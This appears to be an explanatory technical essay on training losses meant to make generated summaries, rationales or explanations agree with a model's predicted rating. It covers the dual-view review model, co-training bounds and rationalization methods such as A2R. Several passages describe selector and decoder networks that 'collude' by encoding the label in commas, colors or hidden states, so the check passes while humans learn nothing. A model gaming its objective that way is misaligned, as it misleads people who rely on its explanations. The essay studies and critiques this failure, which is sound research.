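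Training passes the inconsistency penalty's gradient back through the summary-view classifier into the decoder's states, and through the source-view classifier into the encoder's states. It then adjusts the weights that produced those states, so the penalty can affect the headline. Unlike penalties that work from the text itself, this one acts on the states that generate the words.

If both classifiers gave the gold label a probability of 1, their label losses and the penalty would all be zero. The penalty therefore has an effect only on reviews where at least one classifier is wrong or unsure.

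#### Loss and label can diverge

The inconsistency loss compares probability distributions rather than the labels people compare, so it can be small even when the labels differ. For example, if the source view assigns 0.46 to 3 stars and 0.42 to 4 stars, and the summary view assigns 0.42 and 0.46, with the other ratings equal, the two views predict different labels but the loss is only 0.004.

The formula also ignores the order of the ratings. Suppose the source view assigns a probability of 0.80 to 3 stars and 0.05 to each of the other ratings. The loss is 2.08 whether the summary view assigns its 0.80 to 4 stars or to 1 star, although a reader would consider 1 star a much worse clash.

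### Performance against earlier models

Chan and colleagues trained and tested the model separately on each of the four Amazon domains. The training sets range from 104,296 reviews for toys to 1,200,601 for films, and the test sets from 8,000 to 20,000. They ran every experiment five times with different *random seeds*, which determine the network's starting weights and other random choices, and averaged the results. Averaging helps because two runs of the same model can easily differ by a point or more.

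The baselines for the dual-view model are two networks that only summarize, two that only classify, and four that do both. The last four are the 2018 model and Max, each with and without copying. Copying matters for a fair comparison because many words in the headlines come from the reviews.

The table shows macro F1 scores for sentiment, with the spread over the five runs. The column for the best earlier model shows the competitor that scored highest in each domain.

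| Domain | Ma and colleagues | Best earlier model | Dual-view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 53.49 ± 0.83 | 54.21 ± 1.21 | 56.31 ± 0.67 |
| Films | 60.67 ± 0.40 | 61.14 ± 0.38 | 62.00 ± 0.19 |
| Toys | 54.24 ± 1.05 | 55.02 ± 0.49 | 55.70 ± 0.86 |
| Home | 58.51 ± 0.46 | 59.32 ± 0.72 | 60.73 ± 0.55 |

The dual-view model has the highest score in every domain. It beats the 2018 model by 1.3 to 2.8 points, and Chan and colleagues found that most of its gains over that model and over Max were statistically significant. For toys, it leads the best competitor by 0.68 points, which is within the spread of the runs.

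In three of the four domains, the best competitor is a plain classifier that does not generate summaries. It has one recurrent layer and the same two-pass attention as the dual-view classifiers. So on this measure, training on headlines as well as ratings gave the earlier joint models no advantage over a good classifier trained on ratings alone.

The gains in summarization are smaller. On sports reviews, the dual-view model scores 16.79 on ROUGE-1, compared with 15.74 for the 2018 model and 16.13 for a standard summarizer with copying. On toy reviews, it leads that summarizer by 0.10, with a spread of 0.30. All these scores are low because there are many ways to write a headline. The dual-view summaries contain 15.4% of the words in customers' headlines for sports reviews, or about one word per headline.

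### Removing the penalty

The dual-view model differs from its predecessors in several ways, so its lead over them doesn't show what the penalty contributes. Chan and colleagues tested this on the Sports data with an *ablation*, which means retraining the model without one component. In the table, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and balanced accuracy averages the share of correct predictions over the five gold ratings.

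| Measure | With penalty | Without | Gap | Spread over seeds, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 56.31 | 55.95 | 0.36 | ± 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 54.28 | 53.95 | 0.33 | ± 0.63 |
| ROUGE-1 | 16.79 | 16.38 | 0.41 | ± 0.26 |
| ROUGE-2 | 6.98 | 6.70 | 0.28 | ± 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L | 16.55 | 16.15 | 0.40 | ± 0.25 |

Chan and colleagues conclude that both tasks get noticeably worse without the penalty. The spread between runs supports this for the summaries but not for the labels. They don't report the spread for the runs without the penalty. If it is about the same as with the penalty, and the ± figures are standard deviations, two averages of five runs would typically differ by about 0.42 points of macro F1 by chance, more than the observed 0.36. For ROUGE-1, the typical chance difference is 0.16 points, and the observed gap is two and a half times as large. For ROUGE-2, the observed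 gap is more than four times the typical chance difference.

Even taken at face value, the penalty's 0.36-point gain in macro F1 is a small part of the 2.82 points that separate the dual-view model from the 2018 model. Without the penalty, the dual-view model would still beat every competitor on the Sports data. Other components matter more for the labels. Reducing the encoder to a single layer lowers macro F1 by 1.93 points, and replacing the classifiers' attention with max pooling lowers it by 0.95. For the summaries, the penalty accounts for a larger share of the gain, 0.41 of the 0.66 ROUGE-1 points by which the model beats the standard summarizer, though removing the copying lowers ROUGE-1 by 1.46 points.

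The penalty's clearest effect is on agreement between the two classifiers, which it directly trains. On the 9,000 Sports validation reviews, the classifiers predicted different labels in 11.9% of cases without the penalty and in 6.3% with it. The model had not trained on these reviews, so the gain in agreement extended beyond the training examples.

The two classifiers already agreed on 88.1% of the reviews without any penalty. A high rate is expected because they learn from the same gold labels, their inputs come from the same encoder, and most of the ratings are 4 or 5 stars. The penalty removed nearly half of the remaining disagreements, but macro F1 on the test data hardly changed. If most of the new agreements had come from one view correcting the other, the labels should have improved more. In many of the 500 or so reviews where the views newly agreed, probably either both gave the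 same wrong label or the summary view adopted a label that the source view already had right.

### Seven examples

The 6.3% is how often two classifiers that work from hidden states disagree. It doesn't measure how often a person who read the finished summary would assign a different rating from the predicted one. Chan and colleagues separately examined whether the summaries are consistent with the predicted labels, using seven examples. They don't report how often the summary text and the predicted label disagree, as judged by either human readers or a classifier given only the summary.

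The examples set the dual-view model beside the 2018 model with copying added. In four of them, Chan and colleagues judge the older model's summary and label inconsistent:

| Customer | Ma and colleagues, with copying | Dual-view |
|---|---|---|
| 3: "you get what you pay for" | 3: "not worth the money" | 3: "you get what you pay for" |
| 1: "do not buy it" | 1: "this thing is okay" | 1: "not worth it" |
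| 1: "worst toaster i have ever owned" | 2: "worst toaster i have ever owned" | 1: "worst toaster i have ever owned" |
| 5: "best for side/stomach sleepers" | 3: "good for side/stomach sleepers" | 5: "comfortable for side/stomach sleepers" |

In the first two rows, the labels are the same and the dual-view model has the better summary. In the toaster row, the summaries are identical and only the labels differ. The sleepers row is similar, since both summaries are favorable and the main change is in the label, from 3 stars to 5. So in two of the four cases, the pair became consistent because the classifier was more accurate, with little or no change to the summary.

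In the other three examples, the older model's summary leaves out the customer's opinion. For a rangefinder, the customer had written "works great for less money". The older model generated "it 's a rangefinder", and the dual-view model generated "great for the price". For a daybed, the older model generated "5-piece daybed ensemble", and the dual-view model put "paramount stockton" in front of it. Chan and colleagues read "paramount" as praise, but it may well be part of the product's name, because the customer's headline continues with "twin leggett & platt - home textiles" and looks like a product listing. If so, the longer summary expresses no more opinion than the shorter one.

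The examples can't be used to estimate a rate. All seven dual-view labels match the customer's rating, but a model that was right on 73% of reviews, roughly the accuracy of the 2018 model on sports, would label seven random reviews correctly only about one time in nine. Two of the seven customers gave 1 star, although such ratings make up 3% to 6% of the training data. Whoever chose the examples evidently wanted to illustrate a range of cases, which is reasonable for a case study.

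They also don't isolate the effect of the inconsistency loss. The two models have different encoders and classifiers, and the dual-view model would probably have produced some of the better pairs without the loss. A direct test would have people rate random samples of summaries from the dual-view model with and without the loss, without showing them the reviews or labels, and compare the rates of agreement.

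### Related and later losses

The name "inconsistency loss" is older than the dual-view model. *A Unified Model for Extractive and Abstractive Summarization using Inconsistency Loss* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) used it for a penalty on disagreement between two levels of attention, one over a document's sentences and one over its words. That penalty, which involves no label, keeps a summarizer from concentrating on words in sentences to which it gives little weight.

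Two papers from 2021 use a KL penalty under the same name, though neither cites Chan and colleagues. Cui and Hu (2021), in *Topic-Guided Abstractive Multi-Document Summarization*, summarize groups of news articles. Their penalty compares the mixture of topics in the articles with the mixture the decoder uses while writing. Removing it lowered ROUGE-1 from 47.10 to 46.69, a difference of 0.41 that happens to match the gap Chan and colleagues found. The scores are averages over three runs, and Cui and Hu don't report the spread.

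*Unified Dual-view Cognitive Model for Interpretable Claim Verification* (Wu, Rao and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to using such a penalty for explanations. Its model predicts whether a claim is true from articles or comments that respond to it. One part generates a sequence of evidence from all the responses together, and another picks out fragments from a few responses that differ strongly from each other. The penalty applies the KL formula to the numbers that represent the two sets of evidence, rather than to two predicted labels. Without the penalty, macro F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.782 on claims from the fact-checking site Snopes and from 0.525 to 0.508 on claims from PolitiFact.

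Wu and colleagues illustrate the effect with the false claim that 120 million people had died of COVID-19. The model's fragment selector had picked "this video screenshot shows", which makes the claim look well supported. The final highlighted evidence drops this fragment and keeps phrases such as "a serious error". Wu and colleagues count this as an improvement in interpretability. The highlighted evidence is more sensible, but one example can't show whether it is also a more accurate account of the prediction.

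These papers show that similar penalties can bring small gains in other tasks. They don't replicate the dual-view result, since they compare topics or evidence rather than sentiment labels. Chan and colleagues released their code, but nobody seems to have published a replication of their Sports ablation or of the fall in disagreement from 11.9% to 6.3%.

The scores are now out of date. Chan and colleagues trained recurrent networks on one product domain at a time, starting from word representations learned from the same reviews. By the end of 2025, researchers were fine-tuning large language models for the task, as in *SumForU* (2025), which adapts summaries of Amazon reviews to a description of the shopper.

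## What agreement between two views can and cannot guarantee

With the inconsistency loss, the two classifiers in the dual-view model gave the same label to 93.7% of the Sports validation reviews. To infer that users would find the headline and the label in agreement about as often, we have to assume that the summary-view classifier gives the model's own headlines the ratings that a reader would give them. To treat the agreement as a sign that the label is right, we also have to assume that the two classifiers make their mistakes independently.

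### Hidden states and words

The summary-view classifier takes the decoder's hidden states as input, not the words of the headline. In Chan and colleagues' equations, the decoder's starting state comes straight from the encoder. The decoder can therefore hold information about the review's sentiment before it generates any words, and it can carry that information from step to step regardless of which words it generates.

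A headline can therefore be neutral while the states behind it are not. Suppose one number in the state, s, is +1 for a favorable review and −1 for an unfavorable one, and the decoder scores three candidates for its next word:

| Word | Score | Favorable (s = +1) | Unfavorable (s = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bowls" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "lovely" | 1 + 0.5s | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| "flimsy" | 1 − 0.5s | 0.5 | 1.5 |

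The decoder writes "bowls" in both cases. The summary-view classifier can still use s to distinguish them, so it can agree with the source view on every review while a reader learns nothing from the headline. The inconsistency loss would then be close to zero and would not train the decoder to write "lovely" or "flimsy". Only the summary loss could do that, on reviews where the customer used such a word.

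*Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes *classifier-based probing*, in which researchers freeze a trained model and train a small classifier on its hidden states to find out what information the states encode. If the classifier can predict sentiment, the states contain information about sentiment, but the model may not have used it to choose its words. The summary-view classifier is a weaker check than such a probe because its decoder is not frozen, so training adjusts the decoder's states to make them easier to classify.

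### Customers' headlines and generated headlines

The words do leave traces in the states, since each one goes into the next state. During training, though, teacher forcing means that these words come from the customer's headline. Chan and colleagues measured how much this matters by running the trained model on the same Sports reviews in both ways. The table gives macro F1 scores:

| Reviews | Headline fed to the decoder | Source view | Summary view | Average of the two |
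|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | customer's | 54.81 | 56.86 | 56.06 |
| Validation | generated | 54.81 | 54.26 | 54.86 |
| Test | customer's | 56.31 | 58.62 | 57.44 |
| Test | generated | 56.31 | 55.56 | 56.28 |

When the summary view uses the customer's headline, it scores 2.31 points higher than the source view on the test data. With generated headlines, its score drops by 3.06 points, to 0.75 below the source view. The source view's score doesn't change because it doesn't use the headline.

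Chan and colleagues attribute the drop to the decoder's errors, which build up in its states. But part of it probably has another cause. The customer who wrote the headline also chose the stars, so the headline is extra evidence about the gold label. A review may read like 4 stars until one sees the customer's headline, "smaller than expected". A generated headline contains no information about the customer beyond what is in the review, so even a flawless one wouldn't provide that extra evidence. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

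The comparison offers some reassurance about the hidden states. The reviews were the same in both runs, so the decoder started from the same state each time, and only the words fed back into it differed. A summary view that relied entirely on the starting state would have scored the same both times. The score changed by three points, so the classifier evidently responds to the words, but we can't tell from this how much of its prediction depends on them.

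The inconsistency loss has the same gap between training and use, because it compares the source view's prediction only with one based on the customer's headline, not with one based on the summary the model generates.

Chan and colleagues report disagreement rates of 11.9% without the loss and 6.3% with it on the Sports validation set, but they don't say whether the decoder was working from customers' headlines or its own. This matters because only the rate for generated headlines applies to what users see. The F1 scores don't show which headlines were used, because two classifiers with similar scores can disagree often or rarely. It also isn't obvious which rate would be higher, since customers' headlines contain information that the source view lacks, generated headlines contain the decoder's mistakes, and either can cause disagreement. The code is public, so anyone who retrains the model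 can count the disagreements with both kinds of headline.

Chan and colleagues also tried averaging the two classifiers' probability distributions. With generated headlines, this lowered macro F1 by 0.03 points for sports, 0.10 for films and 0.15 for toys, and raised it by 0.19 for household goods. All four changes are smaller than the spread between training runs. Averaging two classifiers of similar strength usually helps if they misclassify different reviews, because a confident correct prediction can outweigh an unsure wrong one. Here it made almost no difference, which suggests that they mostly misclassify the same reviews.

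### When agreement limits error

There is a theory of when agreement between classifiers can stand in for correct labels. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) wanted to classify university web pages using a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. They used two *views* of each page, the words on the page and the words in the links that point to it. A program might start from the weak clue that a link containing "my advisor" probably leads to a faculty page. It treats the pages behind such links as faculty pages and learns from their text that "research interests" is another clue. That clue identifies more faculty pages, the links pointing to those pages provide more training examples, and the process repeats.

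Blum and Mitchell assume that each view alone is enough to determine the label. Two correct classifiers, one for each view, will then always agree, so if a pair disagrees on an unlabeled page, at least one of the two is wrong. How many wrong pairs this eliminates depends on how the views are related. If the two views are always identical, even a wrong classifier agrees with a copy of itself, so checking for agreement does not eliminate any wrong classifier.

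Agreement is most informative when the views are *conditionally independent given the label*. For web pages, this means that among pages with the same label, the words on a page don't help predict the words in the links to it. Blum and Mitchell call this assumption somewhat plausible, since different people write the page and the link, but add that their own theorem makes it look less plausible. If the assumption held and there were two labels, only four pairs of classifiers would agree on every example: the correct pair, the correct pair with its labels swapped, one that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no". One weak clue would then be enough to pick out the correct pair, but real problems are seldom that easy.

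The last two pairs show that two views can agree perfectly when neither uses the input. Two classifiers that always predict "5 stars" never disagree, and on the Sports data they would be right about 61% of the time.

Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, proved a limit on error that depends on how often two classifiers disagree. They start from the observation that conditionally independent views can share information only through the label. If two classifiers agree most of the time, and don't just repeat one answer, both must therefore reveal a lot about the label. For a large sample, and classifiers that always give an answer, the limit for each label is approximately

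error ≤ d / (1 − 2d).

For each label, the error is the share of examples with that label that the first classifier gets wrong, and d is how often the first classifier gives a different label when the second gives that one. The result requires d to be below one half for every label, which excludes the pair that always answers "5 stars". Two classifiers could still agree perfectly while giving every rave 1 star and every complaint 5, so a few labeled examples are needed to determine which label is which.

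If the dual-view classifiers disagreed 6.3% of the time at every star rating, the limit would be 0.063 / 0.874, or 7.2%. But the model's balanced accuracy on the Sports test data is 54.28%, so its error rate averaged over the five ratings is about 46%. Part of the gap may come from the rare ratings, where the views probably disagree more often, which would raise the limit. Chan and colleagues don't report disagreement rates for each rating. Even with those rates, the limit wouldn't apply, because the dual-view model violates the independence condition.

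After training, the review determines the headline. A 3-star review of bowls and a 3-star review of a tent get headlines about different products, so the review predicts the headline far better than its rating does. The review and headline could be conditionally independent given the rating only if the model wrote the same headline for every review with that rating, and such a headline would be useless as a summary.

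Even the weaker assumption that the two classifiers' mistakes are unrelated is unrealistic. If the encoder represents "that's ok for ranch dressing" as praise, both classifiers receive the misreading, one directly and the other through the decoder. Separate encoders would help only partly, since a 3-star review full of compliments would push almost any classifier toward 4. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that conditional independence is at best approximately true in practice and suggest looking for results that allow the views to share a small amount of information beyond the label, but the dual-view model's two views share a great deal. The customer's own headline is closer to a real second view because it isn't computed from the review, although the same person wrote both.

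#### Counting the shared errors

Simple arithmetic shows how much the errors must overlap. Suppose each classifier is right on 730 of 1,000 reviews, about the accuracy Ma and colleagues reported for sports. The middle column of the table assumes the errors are independent given the gold label and equally common at every rating. The ranges depend on whether the wrong answers are spread evenly over the other four ratings or all fall on one. The last column uses only the two accuracies and the 6.3% disagreement.

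| Outcome | Independent errors | 6.3% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 533 | at most 730 |
| Same wrong label | 18 to 73 | at least 207 |
| Different labels | 394 to 449 | 63 |

If their errors were independent, classifiers of this quality would disagree on about 400 of the 1,000 reviews. If they disagree on only 63, they agree on 937. The source view is right on 730 reviews, so both can be right on at most 730, and they must give the same wrong label to at least 207. When the two agree, the label is therefore right at most 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the source view alone.

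Without the penalty, disagreement is 11.9%, and the same calculation gives at least 151 shared errors. If accuracy stays the same, each additional example on which the two views agree raises that minimum by one.

The headline and the label still agree when they share an error. If both classifiers treat the bowl review as a rave and the decoder writes "perfect bowls", the user sees a headline that matches the predicted 5. The training may have been meant to produce exactly this kind of match, but it gives the user no reason to trust the 5.

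### Selected words as the second view

Some models avoid the gap between hidden states and words by making the classifier predict from the rationale itself. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained two networks together on beer reviews. A *selector* reads the whole review and picks out some of its words, and a *predictor* receives only those words and predicts a rating. For a beer rated 5 stars for its look, a good selection would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

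The selector is trained without labels showing which words to choose. The training loss is the squared error of the predicted rating plus two penalties, one for each selected word and one for each switch between selected and unselected text. Selecting "tip over very easily" from the middle of the bowl review would add four word penalties and two switch penalties. Four scattered words would add the same word penalties but eight switch penalties, so the loss favors short phrases.

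Lei and colleagues tested the selections on 994 reviews in which annotators had marked the sentences about each aspect of the beer. The share of selected words that came from the right sentences was 96.3% for appearance, 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. When they took a similar number of words with the highest attention weights in an ordinary classifier, the shares were 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%.

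The predictor receives only the selected words, so the other words can affect its prediction only through the selector, which reads the full review. Yu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* that the selector can infer the label from the full review and encode it in its selection. For example, it could select a period from every positive review and a comma from every negative one, or the first word for one label and the last word for the other. Researchers call this *collusion* or *degeneration*. The predictor is accurate and the selection is as short as possible, but the selection doesn't show what in the review supports the label.

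*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) warns that a selector can create false correlations even in a clean dataset. Nearly every review contains both periods and commas, so neither helps predict the rating. But if the selector picks commas only from negative reviews, any comma the predictor sees indicates a negative rating.

Yu and colleagues found signs of collusion when they trained the 2016 model to judge the appearance of beers from a few selected words. It tended to select colors such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most of these reviews begin by naming the color, so a selector can use some colors as a code for "positive" and others for "negative". The code didn't generalize well to new reviews, where accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier given the full text. For a beer that looked "pretty gross, actually, like swamp water", the selected words included "yellow"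 and two instances of "no", but not "gross".

The problem got worse when Yu and colleagues gave the selector a label that another classifier had already predicted from the full text. This is a label-first design, and it makes a code easier to learn because the selector no longer has to work out the label. To detect the effect, they trained a separate predictor on the words that the selector left behind. These are the accuracies on reviews of appearance alone, where a classifier with the full text reached 87.1%:

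| Selector | From the selected words | From the leftover words |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 model | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Given the predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Given the label, with a penalty on leftovers | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The selector in the second row left out most of the real evidence, since the leftover words predicted the label almost as well as the full review did. Even words left over from a random selection gave only 83.1%. Checking only the label would not reveal this problem, because the selector does very well on that check.

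The remedy in the third row trains the selector against the leftover predictor, so the selector's loss rises when the label can be predicted from the leftovers. Selecting a comma then raises that loss, because "pretty gross" remains among the leftovers. With this training, accuracy from the selected words fell by less than two points, while accuracy from the leftovers fell by more than twelve.

A decoder and a summary-view classifier could also develop a code, but teacher forcing limits it to the decoder's hidden states, as with the number s in the bowl example. The decoder can't put a signal in the words during training because those words come from customers. A model trained on headlines it generates itself could put the code in the words. It could learn to write "these bowls" for 5 stars and "the bowls" for 3, and a classifier that reads the finished words would pick up the difference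 while human readers would not.

### Tying two predictors together

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2021) studies a related failure, called *interlocking*, that can occur without the selector and predictor sharing a code. The predictor learns only from the sentences the selector passes to it. If the selector starts with uninformative sentences, the predictor adapts to them and does badly on better ones, so training does not push the selector to switch.

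Their example has two sentences, and the first is more informative. The losses are:

| | Predictor used to sentence 1 | Predictor used to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

Suppose the networks have settled in the lower right corner, with a loss of 2. The upper left has a loss of only 1, but neither network can get there by changing alone. Training that follows the loss downhill can't get there either, because the loss would have to rise first. If the selector picks sentence 1 with probability p, the expected loss is 2 + 8p with the predictor fitted to sentence 2 and 20 − 19p with the one fitted to sentence 1. With the better predictor at each p, the loss rises from 2 to about 7.3 at p = 2/3 before it falls to 1 at p = 1.

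This holds in general because the expected loss of any fixed predictor is a straight line in p. The minimum of several straight lines is a *concave* function, a curve that bends downward, so its low points are at the ends. Yu and colleagues prove the same for any number of sentences.

#### The penalty

Their solution, A2R, adds a second predictor that sees the whole text. The selector gives each word or sentence a weight. The *soft predictor* uses the full review with these weights, while the *hard predictor* gets only the parts with the highest weights. A penalty ties their predictions together. Training minimizes

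- for the hard predictor, its own label loss plus λ · JS,
- for the selector and the soft predictor, the soft predictor's label loss plus λ · JS.

JS, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, averages two KL divergences, each measured from one of the distributions to the midpoint between them. Unlike the KL divergence in the dual-view model, it is the same in both directions and can't exceed 0.69 nats. For the two bowl distributions whose KL divergence was 0.67 one way and 0.78 the other, the JS divergence is 0.17.

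The soft predictor can learn from a sentence that isn't currently selected, as long as the sentence has some weight. If the sentence proves informative, the selector can raise its weight until it replaces the old selection. The penalty keeps the selector from relying on information that is spread over the whole review and would be lost when the hard predictor receives only a part. After training, Yu and colleagues discard the soft predictor, so the final label comes only from the selected text.

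Like the dual-view design, this ties a prediction from the full review to a prediction from a short text. The two predictors share their recurrent layers, so they aren't independent either. The main difference is that the hard predictor uses words the user can read.

#### Results with a planted clue

To test the method, Yu and colleagues planted a false clue in beer reviews. They put a comma or a period at the start of the first sentence and made the mark match the label 70%, 75% or 80% of the time. The labels were about aroma or palate, but the first sentence is usually about appearance. It contained the true rationale in at most 0.5% of the test reviews. F1 in the table measures how well the selected words match those human annotators marked.

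| Aspect and reliability of the mark | Model | Label accuracy | F1 of selection | First sentence selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 70% | 2016 design | 84.7% | 63.4 | 12.6% |
| | A2R | 85.5% | 69.0 | 12.2% |
| Aroma, 80% | 2016 design | 83.3% | 3.4 | 99.9% |
| | A2R | 85.8% | 53.2 | 29.8% |
| Palate, 75% | 2016 design | 80.0% | 0.6 | 100.0% |
| | A2R | 82.8% | 47.9 | 22.0% |
| Palate, 80% | 2016 design | 82.0% | 0.6 | 100.0% |
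| | A2R | 83.6% | 43.5 | 29.6% |

With the more reliable marks, the 2016 design selected the first sentence almost every time. Its labels were still right at least 80% of the time, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have found nothing wrong. The penalty removed most of the problem, but A2R still chose the marked sentence in 22% to 30% of reviews in those three settings.

The pattern is similar without planted clues. On ordinary beer reviews, A2R raised the F1 of the selection from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, while label accuracy rose by only 0.7 and 0.2 points. For appearance, where Yu and colleagues saw no serious interlocking, the selection's F1 hardly changed (72.9 compared with 72.8). On film reviews, F1 rose from 24.1 to 34.9, so A2R's selections still often differed from the annotators'.

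#### Limits

The penalty doesn't always work. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on first sentences alone for 20 rounds before adding the selector. For palate, A2R then selected the first sentence 97.0% of the time, and the F1 of its selection was 0.6, no better than the 2016 design. Setting λ to zero didn't help, even though the soft predictor should in theory avoid interlocking. They suspect that the long initial training had left the predictor with gradients too small to learn from.

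The planted clues were also less reliable than the reviewers' real comments, so the soft predictor could improve by relying on them less. If a false clue predicts the label better than the real reasons do, both predictors can rely on it, and the penalty for disagreement between them will be zero.

*Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) objects that A2R handles only one aspect at a time, can't rule out interlocking and needs someone to tune λ. The last objection is less serious because Yu and colleagues found that values from 0.1 to 2.0 worked reasonably well on beer reviews. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) keeps A2R's Jensen–Shannon penalty but uses BERT, a large pretrained language model, as the selector and adds noise during training.

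Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024) argue in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* that the earlier remedies only reduce interlocking. They train the selector and predictor separately so that the two networks can't lock each other in place. To do this, they use a genetic search that tries many candidate selectors and builds new ones from the best. Their model beat several competitors on one synthetic and one real dataset.

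Collusion is harder to rule out. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* reports that the most effective of a group of earlier remedies was to have the selector and predictor share a single encoder, which makes the two views less independent. It also cites an argument from 2022 that some existing methods aren't guaranteed to prevent degeneration.

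## Other ways to make an explanation match its prediction

Chan and colleagues' inconsistency loss acts on hidden states and pulls two classifiers toward each other. Other researchers have tied text to label differently. Most of their designs differ in whether the training signal depends on hidden states or finished words, whether it pushes the text toward the gold label or the predicted one, and whether the label or the text comes first.

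What agreement between an explanation and a prediction means depends on how the method produces it. If the training signal is computed from hidden states, the model can satisfy it without changing a word of the text. If the signal targets the gold label, the model learns to write text that fits the customer's rating, even where it predicts something else. Text generated after the label can match it simply because the generator received the label as input.

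### The explanation factor

Two years before the dual-view model, Liu, Yin and Wang (2018), in *Towards Explainable NLP*, trained a classifier and an explanation generator on a shared encoder. They argued that simply adding the two losses leaves the explanations more or less independent of the predicted labels. To address this, they first trained a second classifier, C, to predict the rating from human-written explanations alone. They then applied C to the explanations that the main model generated during its training.

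The *explanation factor* compares three probabilities, each of them the probability of the true class:

EF = |p_classified − p_gold| + |p_classified − p_pred|.

The main classifier computes p_pred from the whole review, while C computes p_classified from the generated explanation and p_gold from the human one. Suppose the true rating of the bowls is 3 stars. The main classifier gives 3 stars a probability of 0.7, and C gives it 0.9 from the human explanation but only 0.4 from the generated one. Then EF = |0.4 − 0.9| + |0.4 − 0.7| = 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

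The factor multiplies the ordinary loss L (label loss plus explanation loss), and the product is added to L:

L_final = L + L · EF = L · (1 + EF).

The bowl review therefore counts 1.8 times as much as it would with L alone. EF lies between 0 and 2, so the multiplier lies between 1 and 3. Liu, Yin and Wang kept the plain L in the sum because the product alone could fall to zero when the three probabilities agreed, even if the generated explanation was nothing like the human one.

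C takes finished text as input, which avoids the gap between states and words. But choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step, so a tiny change in the network's weights usually doesn't change the words, and therefore doesn't change C's output. Liu, Yin and Wang don't explain how gradients would pass back through the words. If none do, EF only gives mismatched reviews more weight in training, and the direction of each adjustment comes entirely from L, whose targets are the gold label and the human explanation.

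The formula also does little to match explanations to wrong predictions. Suppose the main classifier confidently predicts 5 stars and gives the true class, 3 stars, a probability of only 0.1, while p_gold is 0.9. Any p_classified from 0.1 to 0.9 then gives the same total, 0.8. Within that range, a text that C classifies as 3 stars scores no better than one it classifies as 5. A text it classifies as 1 star can also score 0.8, because EF ignores how C divides the remaining probability.

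The experiments used two datasets. Reviews of electronics from the website PCMag come with a score from 1.0 to 5.0 in half points and three short comments (positive, negative and neutral), which served as the explanation. In the Skytrax airline reviews, the "explanation" consists of five numbers, the passenger's ratings for seat comfort, cabin staff, food, in-flight environment and value. The table shows accuracy on the overall score:

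| Data and model | Without EF | With EF | C, given the human explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCMag, text generator | 42.58% | 43.67% | 46.73% |
| Skytrax, recurrent network | 38.06% | 39.20% | 45.00% |
| Skytrax, convolutional network | 37.06% | 39.02% | 45.00% |

The PCMag gain amounts to about 15 of the 1,356 test reviews, and Liu, Yin and Wang report no spread between runs. As the last column shows, C is wrong more than half the time even when given the human explanation, so it is an unreliable standard for the generated ones. The generated explanations did become more similar to the human ones. The overlap score BLEU-1 rose from 36.1 to 40.1 for the positive comments and from 33.3 to 35.9 for the negative ones. Accuracy on the five airline scores also rose, by 0.5 to 3.6 points.

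None of these figures is a rate of agreement between explanation and label. The closest is a comparison in which five judges per item chose the explanation that better fitted the classification, for 100 items. The version with EF won 51.37% of the comparisons and lost 42.38%. But the sample contained only reviews that both models had classified correctly, so the gold and predicted labels were the same, and the result can't show which one the explanations follow.

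The factor does not check whether the generated comments contradict each other. In one printed example, for a television rated 4.0, the positive comment includes "Good black levels" and the negative one includes "Mediocre black levels". C can still extract a suitable rating from the pair.

### A second rating head

CER, the recommender of Raczyński and colleagues, instead trains its explanations to match the predicted label, which is a rating. Its input is the identities of a user and an item and some of the item's features, such as a hotel's pool, without a review. Its network is a *transformer*, in which the state at each position can draw on the positions before it. A small network on top, the rating head, predicts the rating. A second head applies max pooling to the states at the explanation's positions and estimates the rating from the result. The extra loss is the squared difference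 between the two ratings. If the rating head outputs 4.5 and the second head 2.5, the loss is 4.

The choice of target matters when the rating head is wrong. Suppose the rating head predicts 5 for a user who would give 3. If the second head were trained on the gold rating, training would push the explanation to read like a 3, and the user would see it next to a 5. Raczyński and colleagues give this as their reason for using the predicted rating instead, which pushes the explanation to fit the rating the system displays.

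The paper describes the second head as using only the generated text, with no information about the user or item, but its equations don't fully match that description. During training, the input sequence contains the reference explanation, as in teacher forcing, so the pooled states belong to reference words. Those states also come from the transformer's last layer, so they can contain information about the user and item.

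Together, the two facts weaken the loss in exactly the cases for which the target was chosen. Suppose the reference explanation is "the pool is tiny", the user gave 2 stars and the rating head predicts 5. The second head must then predict 5 from a complaint. It can only do this by using what the states contain about the user and the item, which the rating head also uses. The loss then falls as the second head learns to ignore the words.

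The penalty did no visible damage to CER's ratings, whose average error stayed within 0.01 stars of that of its predecessor, PETER+. In human checks, explanations also matched ratings somewhat more often in CER than in PETER+. The second head is not used after training, so any benefit must come from changes in the layers it shares with the other head and the text generator.

### Generating the text from the label

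Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Coherency Improved Explainable Recommendation via Large Language Model*, argue that pooling captures too little of a sentence's context. In their system, CIER, a large language model, Llama 2, first predicts the rating and then writes the explanation with that rating as part of its input. CIER has no penalty for disagreement between the two.

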